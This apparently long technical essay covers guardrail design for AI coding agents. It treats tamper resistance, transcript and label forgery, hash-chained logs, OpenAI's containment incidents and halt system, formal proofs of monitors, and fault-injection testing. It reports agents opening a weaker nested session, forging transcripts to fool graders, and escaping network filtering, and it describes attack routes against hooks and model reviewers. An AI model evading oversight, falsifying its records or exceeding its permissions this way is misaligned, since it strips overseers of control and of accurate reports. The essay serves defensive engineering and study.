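An agent can evade its guardrail without altering it by starting a second agent with a weaker one. When OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour under new monitoring, it found that a model had opened a nested Codex session with weaker checks to reach a tool that did not require them. OpenAI judged the incident low-severity. Administrators can prevent this within one product. OpenAI reports that its own deployment of Codex is limited to the read-only and workspace-writing sandbox modes by a requirement that users cannot override. In Claude Code, an administrator can disable the mode that bypasses permissions, which lets the agent write even to protected directories such as the one that holds the project's settings. Neither setting restricts a different agent program on the same computer.

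### Separating the check from the agent

A check that runs inside the agent's process shares memory with all the other code there. *Hard Stop* (Redreamality, 2026), a blog post about a paper by José Luis Pino, argues that this code can undo the check by replacing its functions while the program runs. This matters most when a harness loads extensions or runs model-written code in the same process. Code that runs in a separate process can't interfere with the check as easily.

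Running the check as a separate process under the agent's account protects it only partly, because the agent's programs can usually stop the process or replace its files. If the check runs under a separate account, the operating system can block both actions, provided the agent has no administrator rights. The check then needs permission to read the project files it judges, and installing and updating it may require rights the developer doesn't have. Running the check on another computer protects it better still, but a network fault can leave the harness without a verdict.

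Moving the decision to a protected service is not enough if the agent can alter the software that enforces it. The service may return "deny" to a harness that the agent has edited to ignore the answer. As with the tool gateways described earlier, keeping the credentials in the protected service prevents a modified harness from acting on remote systems. Restricting local file edits still requires a sandbox.

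Li and colleagues rated both hooks and host sandboxes as tamperproof in their comparison of defences. A hook is tamperproof only if the agent cannot write to the hook's script, the settings that register it or the harness that calls it.

### Transcripts, clocks and environment variables

An agent can change a guardrail's verdict without altering the guardrail if it can change what the guardrail reads. When transcripts are on, Cursor gives each agent hook the path of the conversation transcript. Li and colleagues point out that coding agents write their transcripts to files that their own tools can modify, and that forged records can survive into resumed sessions. A hook that reads the transcript to check whether the user approved a deployment could therefore find a forged approval.

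Labels inside the text have the same weakness. When a subagent reports back, the harness labels the report with its sender, but the report itself can contain a forged label. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code rewrote forged labels, and Gemini CLI encoded the report so that a forged label remained ordinary data. In Codex CLI, a forged label looked the same as a real one.

A harness can protect the user's messages by keeping its own copy outside *W*. It can also attach a cryptographic tag to each message, computed from the text, its position in the conversation and a secret key. If someone changes the text without the key, the message fails verification. The key must be stored where the agent cannot read it, which again requires a separate process or account.

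Time is easier to protect, because the harness can read the system clock itself. It should do so for a rule such as "no deployments before Monday" and apply the rule in ordinary code, which adds almost no overhead. Agents often receive the date as text instead. Li and colleagues put a false date in a note in 30 runs that involved a certificate renewal or a ban on changes. This changed no decisions, because a model that can run commands checks the system clock. When a tool returned a false time, however, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. These tests measured the agents' own decisions, but a model reviewer that takes the time from the transcript would rely on the same tool reply. Even if the harness reads the clock itself, an agent with administrator rights may still be able to change it.

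Environment variables are named values a program receives when it starts. One of them, `PATH`, lists the directories where the system looks for programs, so it can determine which program runs when a hook calls a helper by its short name. In Claude Code, a project's settings can supply environment variables. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any shell command that sets `PATH`, even if the rest of the command only reads. A hook's author should also give the hook a fixed environment and call its helpers by their full paths, although this makes the hook somewhat less portable between computers.

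### When the agent's own words affect the verdict

A language model reviewer is hard to separate fully from the agent it checks. Even if an administrator locks the reviewer's code, instructions and settings, the agent can still change the verdict by writing something persuasive. Rule-based checks also read text from the agent, but an engineer can work out in advance how a rule will treat it, which nobody can fully do for a language model. Li and colleagues describe the problem as a monitor that is outside the agent but still receives text the agent controls.

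Suppose an agent is about to delete a branch and writes, "The user confirmed that this branch is merged." If true, this may be the best reason to allow the deletion, but a false claim may lead the reviewer to allow it by mistake. Claude Code's auto mode would remove the sentence so that it could not mislead the reviewer, but the reviewer might then block a deletion the user wanted.

The reviewer still has to see some text written by the agent, because the agent writes the tool call. A command can contain comments, file names and commit messages, and the reviewer may treat any of these as evidence. Removing comments is safe only if the harness can parse the command correctly, and removing a file name could hide what the action affects.

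A fact that the harness has checked is a better replacement for the agent's explanation. In the branch example, the harness can check in the version-control system whether the branch is merged and look for the confirmation in its protected copy of the user's messages. Somebody has to write a lookup for each kind of fact, and some reasons, such as a guess about what the user would prefer, can't be checked this way.

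Builders can also let the agent's words into a guardrail's input by accident. Cursor passes its general pre-tool hook an input that includes the agent's message about the call. Cursor's prompt-based hooks, which ask a model for a verdict, receive the hook's input automatically. A prompt-based hook on this event would therefore receive the agent's own account of what it is doing. A developer can exclude that account by writing a command hook that removes the field before calling a model.

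### A record the agent cannot rewrite

A local log uses few resources and works offline, but an agent with access to the file can edit it. Li and colleagues found that two of the three coding agents they tested would rewrite their own transcripts when permission checks were off.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete their transcripts, which they wrongly believed a grader would read. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. That rate applies only to agents that had joined an unauthorised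 message board.

Altering future entries and erasing old ones require different defences. To protect old entries, a harness can send each one immediately to a server that accepts additions but no changes. It can also link the entries. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th record and *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, each entry stores:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *r*<sub>i</sub>)

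When each record's fingerprint depends on the one before it, changing one record changes every later fingerprint. An agent that controls the whole file could recompute them all, so the harness must regularly send the latest fingerprint to a server the agent cannot write to. A missing record at the end of the file is harder to detect, and the server needs a way to determine when a record is due.

Neither method ensures that an entry is accurate. If the agent controls the source of a command's description, it can supply a false one, and the server will preserve it. The component that carries out the command should therefore write the record, and it should do so from outside the environment the agent can change.

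Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network verdicts to a company's central logging system. In OpenAI's published example, these records go first to a collector on the same computer as Codex. If Codex can stop or alter that collector, records may never reach the central system. OpenAI also uses an AI agent to examine these logs when a security alert arrives. That agent reads text that Codex wrote, so it has some of the same weakness as a model reviewer, although OpenAI's security team reviews its analysis.

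A remote log can collect source code, customer data and passwords from the agent's work, so the company has to restrict who can read it and how long it keeps entries. The harness also needs a rule for when the log server is unreachable. The harness can stop, or it can continue and store entries locally, where the agent may be able to change them before the connection returns.

### OpenAI's containment and halt measures

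OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. OpenAI then strengthened its security, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades had proved insufficient by September.

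On September 20, a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in network filtering. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

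In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models in environments without internet access, and an automatic system stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes that central system, which connects every workload in which a research model produces output, including training and evaluation. OpenAI designed it to survive failures elsewhere in the company's infrastructure. Unlike many of the hooks described earlier, Control Room fails closed. If it fails, models stop producing output, so an agent that crashed it would also stop its own work.

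The 35 seconds begin when a person or system decides to intervene. If the first alert in the September incident had triggered a halt that fast, the total time would have fallen from nearly three hours to about 15 minutes, almost all of it spent detecting the problem. Halting output prevents only new tool calls, so programs the agent has already started may continue until something else stops them.

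### Do tests on today's agents apply to stronger ones?

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. This approach depends on capable models finding weaknesses before the next model does. The results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. A stronger agent can't use a weakness that OpenAI has already fixed, so the tests have lasting value even if they miss something.

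However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power.

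The September escape supports the doubters only in part. It showed that repairs made after one incident did not close every other route, but the same gap might have been open to a weaker model. In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents shared information and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A test in which one agent fails to alter its guardrail is therefore weak evidence of what hundreds of agents could do by sharing their results.

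How well a test result carries over to the next model also depends on what stopped the agent. If another account owns the guardrail's files, the agent can't alter them by being persuasive. It needs a flaw in the operating system or a mistake in its configuration. A stronger agent is more likely to find one, but engineers can reduce the number of places to look. If a model reviewer stopped the agent, the result depends directly on how persuasive the agent was, so a builder should expect a different result with the next model.

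## Proving and testing that the guardrail works

Test results from today's agents may not hold for stronger ones, so a builder also needs evidence that doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. A mathematical proof can provide that evidence for some parts of a guardrail. For the other parts, the builder has to cause failures deliberately and record whether the agent's action still runs.

### Which parts can be verified

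Anderson wanted analysts to be able to examine and test the whole mechanism, so they could know it works in every case. To do this, they need an exact statement of what the mechanism should do, and the mechanism must be simple enough to check against that statement.

| Part of the guardrail | Exact statement of correct behaviour? | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Yes, the meaning of its rules | Proof |
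| Code that turns a verdict into an effect | Yes, run only on a valid "allow" | Proof, or a test of every case |
| Command parser | Only for a restricted language | Proof for that language, comparison with the real shell |
| Descriptions of tools | Only if someone specifies each tool fully | Review, comparison with observed effects |
| Language-model classifier | No | Measured error rates |

Nobody can completely specify which actions a user would want, and no current method can check a large language model's answer to every possible input. A classifier therefore can't meet Anderson's requirement at present. Builders can only measure its error rates, which vary greatly with the test cases.

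A classifier can work alongside a verified policy engine if the harness runs an action only when both allow it. The classifier's mistakes may then block useful work, but they can't permit anything the engine forbids. If the classifier can override the engine's denials, the proof no longer applies to the combined guardrail.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor has only the current run to go on and can't predict later steps. Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

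1. The policy judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. For example, a policy might forbid an agent from making network requests after it reads a credentials file. The monitor needs only two states, "not read" and "read", and blocks network requests in the "read" state.

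By contrast, a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce the policy "if the agent shuts down a database for maintenance, it eventually starts it again". However long the database has been down, the agent could still restart it at the next step, so the policy is never definitely broken while the agent is running. Stopping the agent would leave the database down for good. A deadline of ten tool calls makes the policy technically enforceable, because the monitor can stop the agent before an eleventh call, but the database would still stay down.

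A deadline of ten minutes would not be enforceable even though it is a safety property, because the monitor can't stop time from passing.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, which is what most agent guardrails do when they deny a call. An insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can both drop and add them. The monitor's output must always obey the policy, and the monitor must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys it.

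Ligatti and colleagues proved that, even with these powers, a monitor can enforce only safety properties when the program can attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must release each action of a lawful run before examining the next. The second condition often holds for agents, because an agent needs the reply to one call before it can choose another.

A monitor can do more if it has information about how runs end. For example, if every session finishes with an explicit exit, the harness can insert a missing database restart just before that exit. The harness then needs credentials to restart the database, and it has to keep working after the agent fails.

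### Agenra's policy language and verified core

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language with an enforcement core written in Lean. In their main example, an agent has to extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and email her the result once. The policy combines several kinds of rule:

- **Labels.** The report is Confidential. A function called `Sanitize` selects approved fields, and its output is Public. A value made from several others takes the most sensitive of their labels.
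- **Flow.** Only Public data may reach the mail tool.
- **Origin.** The body of the email must come from `Sanitize`. The same text from another tool does not qualify.
- **Recipient.** The address must match the one that a designated directory lookup returned.
- **Quota.** The agent may send one email. The user's permissions and a separate application limit must both allow it.

When the agent proposes the email, Python code passes the call to the Lean core. The core retrieves the stored values, checks the rules and uses up the quota before Python runs the mail tool. If the tool fails, the quota stays used up, so a retry can't send a second copy.

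Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved that a call covered by an origin rule goes ahead only if the recorded history shows the required origin. They also proved that both permission lists cover every effect of an allowed call, and that no permission exceeds its quota. Under further assumptions about labels and tools, Confidential data can reach an outside recipient only through a declared release such as `Sanitize`.

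Another theorem concerns policy changes. Widening a permission can block a legitimate task. Suppose a policy lists permission to delete B once, followed by permission to delete A once, and the core always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up and the later deletion of B fails. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

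Agenra can certify that a change preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. In a test on 51 changes written by the researchers, it certified all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change can still make the policy unsafe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two passes the check because every old task still works, but it also permits a second email.

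Agenra can search a finite model of the task for forbidden sequences, but the search takes much longer as the sequences grow. For the report task, a search of up to six events visited 66,575 states in 0.8 seconds, while a search of up to eight visited 12.3 million in 154 seconds.

In trials with an earlier policy, the model Qwen sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacked runs without a guard and in none with Agenra. A guard the researchers wrote by hand also reduced the number to zero. The proofs therefore did not improve the measured result, but they cover calls that the trials never produced.

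These guarantees depend on the application supplying several things correctly:

- an accurate interpretation of the user's request
- descriptions that list every effect of every tool
- correct labels for data sources, and release functions that really remove the secrets
- a complete record of which values each tool used
- a trustworthy directory for addresses
- Python code that runs exactly the call that Lean checked
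- protection of the monitor, and no path to the tools around it

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Agenra needs a policy for each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead judges an agent against a reference agent. Both run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either agent reads any untrusted content. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in that content.

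An assistant might usefully send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, but a rule that nothing an outsider receives may depend on private data would forbid this. Dongol asks only whether an injection reveals more than an ordinary request could. An injected request for the calendar reveals nothing extra, because the attacker could have sent an ordinary meeting request. If the injection also extracts a password-reset code, it does reveal more, because the reference agent never sends that code.

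A leak here is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content but observes different results, because the secrets differ. Write *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> for the secrets in the two runs. The agent is relatively secure if:

If an attacker can tell *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> apart through the agent, an attacker can also tell them apart through the reference agent.

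The definition is weaker than it looks because the attacker may send the reference agent different content for each pair. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a code once and learn whether the guess is right. An agent that reveals the whole code after an injection still counts as secure, because for any two codes there is a guess that tells them apart. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

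The main monitor in the paper keeps a set *C* of tools that the agent may use:

Request for tool *t*: allow if *t* ∈ *C*, otherwise deny

Trusted input *v*: *C* becomes *C* ∪ grant(*v*)

Untrusted read: *C* becomes *C* \ *R*

Once untrusted content arrives, the monitor revokes a set of tools *R*, called the "fence". Dongol proved that the agent is relatively secure for every plan if *R* contains every tool an injection can call and no trusted input gives those tools back. Much like the two-state monitor for the credentials file, this monitor can't compare runs, but it enforces a rule strict enough to guarantee a result about pairs of runs.

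The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the moments when the model obeys are fixed in advance. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the proofs.

### Leaks, hijacks and common designs

An injection can cause harm without revealing anything, for example by making an extra payment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) therefore adds relative integrity, which requires that if an attacker can make the agent do something, some untrusted content can make the reference agent do the same thing, given the same trusted inputs.

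Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. An injection that adds a second payment fails the test, because the reference agent pays only once. An injection that changes the payee passes, because an invoice that named the attacker as payee would have the same effect. To prevent the payee change, a builder has to change the plan or the monitor, for example by adding a list of approved payees.

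The two papers apply these tests to small models of common designs:

| Design | No added leaks | No added actions |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds |
| Revoke tools after that read | Fails | Fails |
| Allow only listed arguments | Holds for the modelled attacks | Fails |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Fails | Fails |
| User approves the exact call | Holds, unless the attacker sees timing | Holds |
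| Limit on calls, used up before the untrusted read | Holds | Holds |
| Limit on calls, not yet used up | Fails | Fails |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Fails | Fails |
| Separate model reads untrusted text, private data untracked | Fails | Holds |
| Separate model reads untrusted text, private data tracked | Holds | Holds, but honest replies are blocked too |

Approving a tool fails because an injected call can use up the approval before the planned call does. The argument list lets a harmless page load even if the plan never called for it. A different injection could make the request depend on a secret, so an attacker who can see whether the page loads learns part of the secret.

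An agent can pass both tests and still be vulnerable. Suppose a support agent uses a model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and an attacker writes an email that makes the model accept anyone. The support agent passes the leak test because the reference agent already confirms correct guesses. It passes the integrity test because the reference agent sends the same reply to an honest customer. It is still vulnerable because the attacker's one email works for every customer, which no honest email does.

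Under the stronger requirement, which Dongol calls relative robustness, the same reference runs must reproduce both the leak and the actions. In recorded data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with prompts, one short input got past the defences of 43 accounts. Dongol selected these accounts as examples, so they don't give a success rate. Comparing the credential in ordinary code fixes the problem whatever the model does.

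The tests also distinguish between published attacks. In EchoLeak, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put private data in an image address, which leaked the data without adding a new kind of action. A 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot let an injection turn off approval prompts by editing a settings file and then run a command. Only the integrity test caught this attack, because the reported command revealed nothing.

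In the models, a fence stopped both attacks, but it can also block legitimate actions. In a banking task, revoking the payment tool when the agent reads a bill also prevents it from paying that bill. A list of approved payees allows the payment, but an injection could still make the agent pay an approved payee twice.

These theorems normally don't apply to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Their models choose each call as they go, so there is no fixed plan and no reference agent for comparison. Coding agents also change course after a denial, while the theorems assume that the model's timing does not depend on the monitor's answers. Builders can still treat the failed designs as warnings, because a weakness in a simple agent is likely to exist in a more flexible one.

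### What a proof leaves open

**Missing rules.** Agenra's proofs were valid for both the first and later versions of its report policy, although each version lacked a rule it needed. The first had no origin rule, so it let the agent send Alice any Public text. When the researchers replayed calls from their trials, the first version allowed five that the later one rejects. The later version still does not restrict what goes into `Sanitize`, so the agent could pass an attacker's text through it and email the result.

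In another Agenra test, the description of a batch tool left out some of the tool's effects. The core checked the listed effects correctly but allowed an undeclared deletion. Tether's proofs have a similar weakness because they depend on its tracer identifying each action correctly.

**Missing routes.** Schneider pointed out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, however obscure. In Dongol's model, a tool call returns only success or failure, so the theorems don't cover an attacker who runs a search engine and could receive private data in a query, then choose the reply based on that data.

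Both lines of work also omit the case where the monitor returns no verdict. Dongol's monitor always returns "allowed" or "denied", and Agenra's formal model excludes exceptions. A builder could deploy either monitor inside a harness that runs the action whenever the monitor crashes, and the proofs would still hold.

### A fault-injection procedure

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system responds. For a guardrail, the main result to record is whether the agent's action ran.

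1. **Choose a harmless action with a visible effect.** The agent could create an empty file with a random name in a disposable container. Set the policy to deny this action, so that the file should never appear.
2. **Set the other protections to permit it.** Otherwise a permission rule or sandbox may block the action and hide the fact that the check failed open. Repeat the tests later with the normal settings.
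3. **Run two controls.** With the check working and set to allow the action, the file should appear. With the check set to deny it, the file should not. Without the first control, a broken test would look like a successful block.
4. **Script the tool call.** A model might decline to make the call or choose a different one.
5. **Inject one fault and confirm that it occurred.** For example, check that the process really stopped.
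6. **Wait, then look for the file.** The wait should be longer than all the harness's timeouts and retries, because a late reply could still release the action. Don't rely on the harness's own message.
7. **Record the result.** Note whether the action ran, which verdict the harness logged and what it told the agent. Then remove the fault and repeat the controls.

The faults should include at least these five types:

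| Fault | Variations | Flaw it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the check | Before the call, during evaluation, just before the reply | The harness treats a lost connection as permission |
| Delay it | Slightly past the time limit, far past it | The action runs at the timeout or after a late reply |
| Corrupt its answer | Empty, incomplete, duplicated, meant for another call | The harness reads an invalid answer as "allow" |
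| Remove a dependency | Policy file, software library, remote service | The check starts without any rules |
| Exceed its limits | Very long input, many simultaneous calls, full disk | The harness skips the check under load |

A builder should run these tests during startup, normal operation and recovery, and repeat them for each release and operating system. The documentation states the default failure behavior for many of the faults, so the tests can also reveal errors in the documentation.

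### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a builder runs 300 trials and the action never runs. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen fault lets it run. The chance of seeing no such failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

| Trials without an open failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
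| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 trials. If the check fails on 0.5% of calls in normal use, and those failures resemble the tested ones, at most about one call in 20,000 would run unchecked.

The bound applies to the mixture of faults as a whole. If the 300 trials contain 60 of each type, the bound for any one type is 4.9%. Reaching 1% for each type takes 299 trials per type, or 1,495 in total.

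Repetition can also make the sample look larger than it is. If the harness always responds to a given fault in the same way, running ten faults 30 times each gives only ten independent results. Even if the builder had drawn those ten faults at random, the upper bound would be about 26%. Varying the timing, input and system load makes the trials more informative.

Random trials, however many, can't bound the failure rate when an attacker chooses the fault, because the attacker can pick the weakest point, just as with routes. A fault that makes up 0.1% of the mixture has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 trials. If that fault always lets the action run, an attacker who finds it will succeed every time. Automated searches for inputs that crash the check can find some of these faults, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

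The builder can protect against an attacker who chooses which fault to cause by making the harness's final decision simple enough to verify completely. The harness should run an action only if the reply has a valid format, contains the verdict "allow", identifies this exact call and arrived in time. These four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations, so an engineer can test them all and check that the action runs in exactly one. If the code blocks the action in every other case, including when the code itself hits an error, it doesn't matter which fault caused the verdict to go missing.
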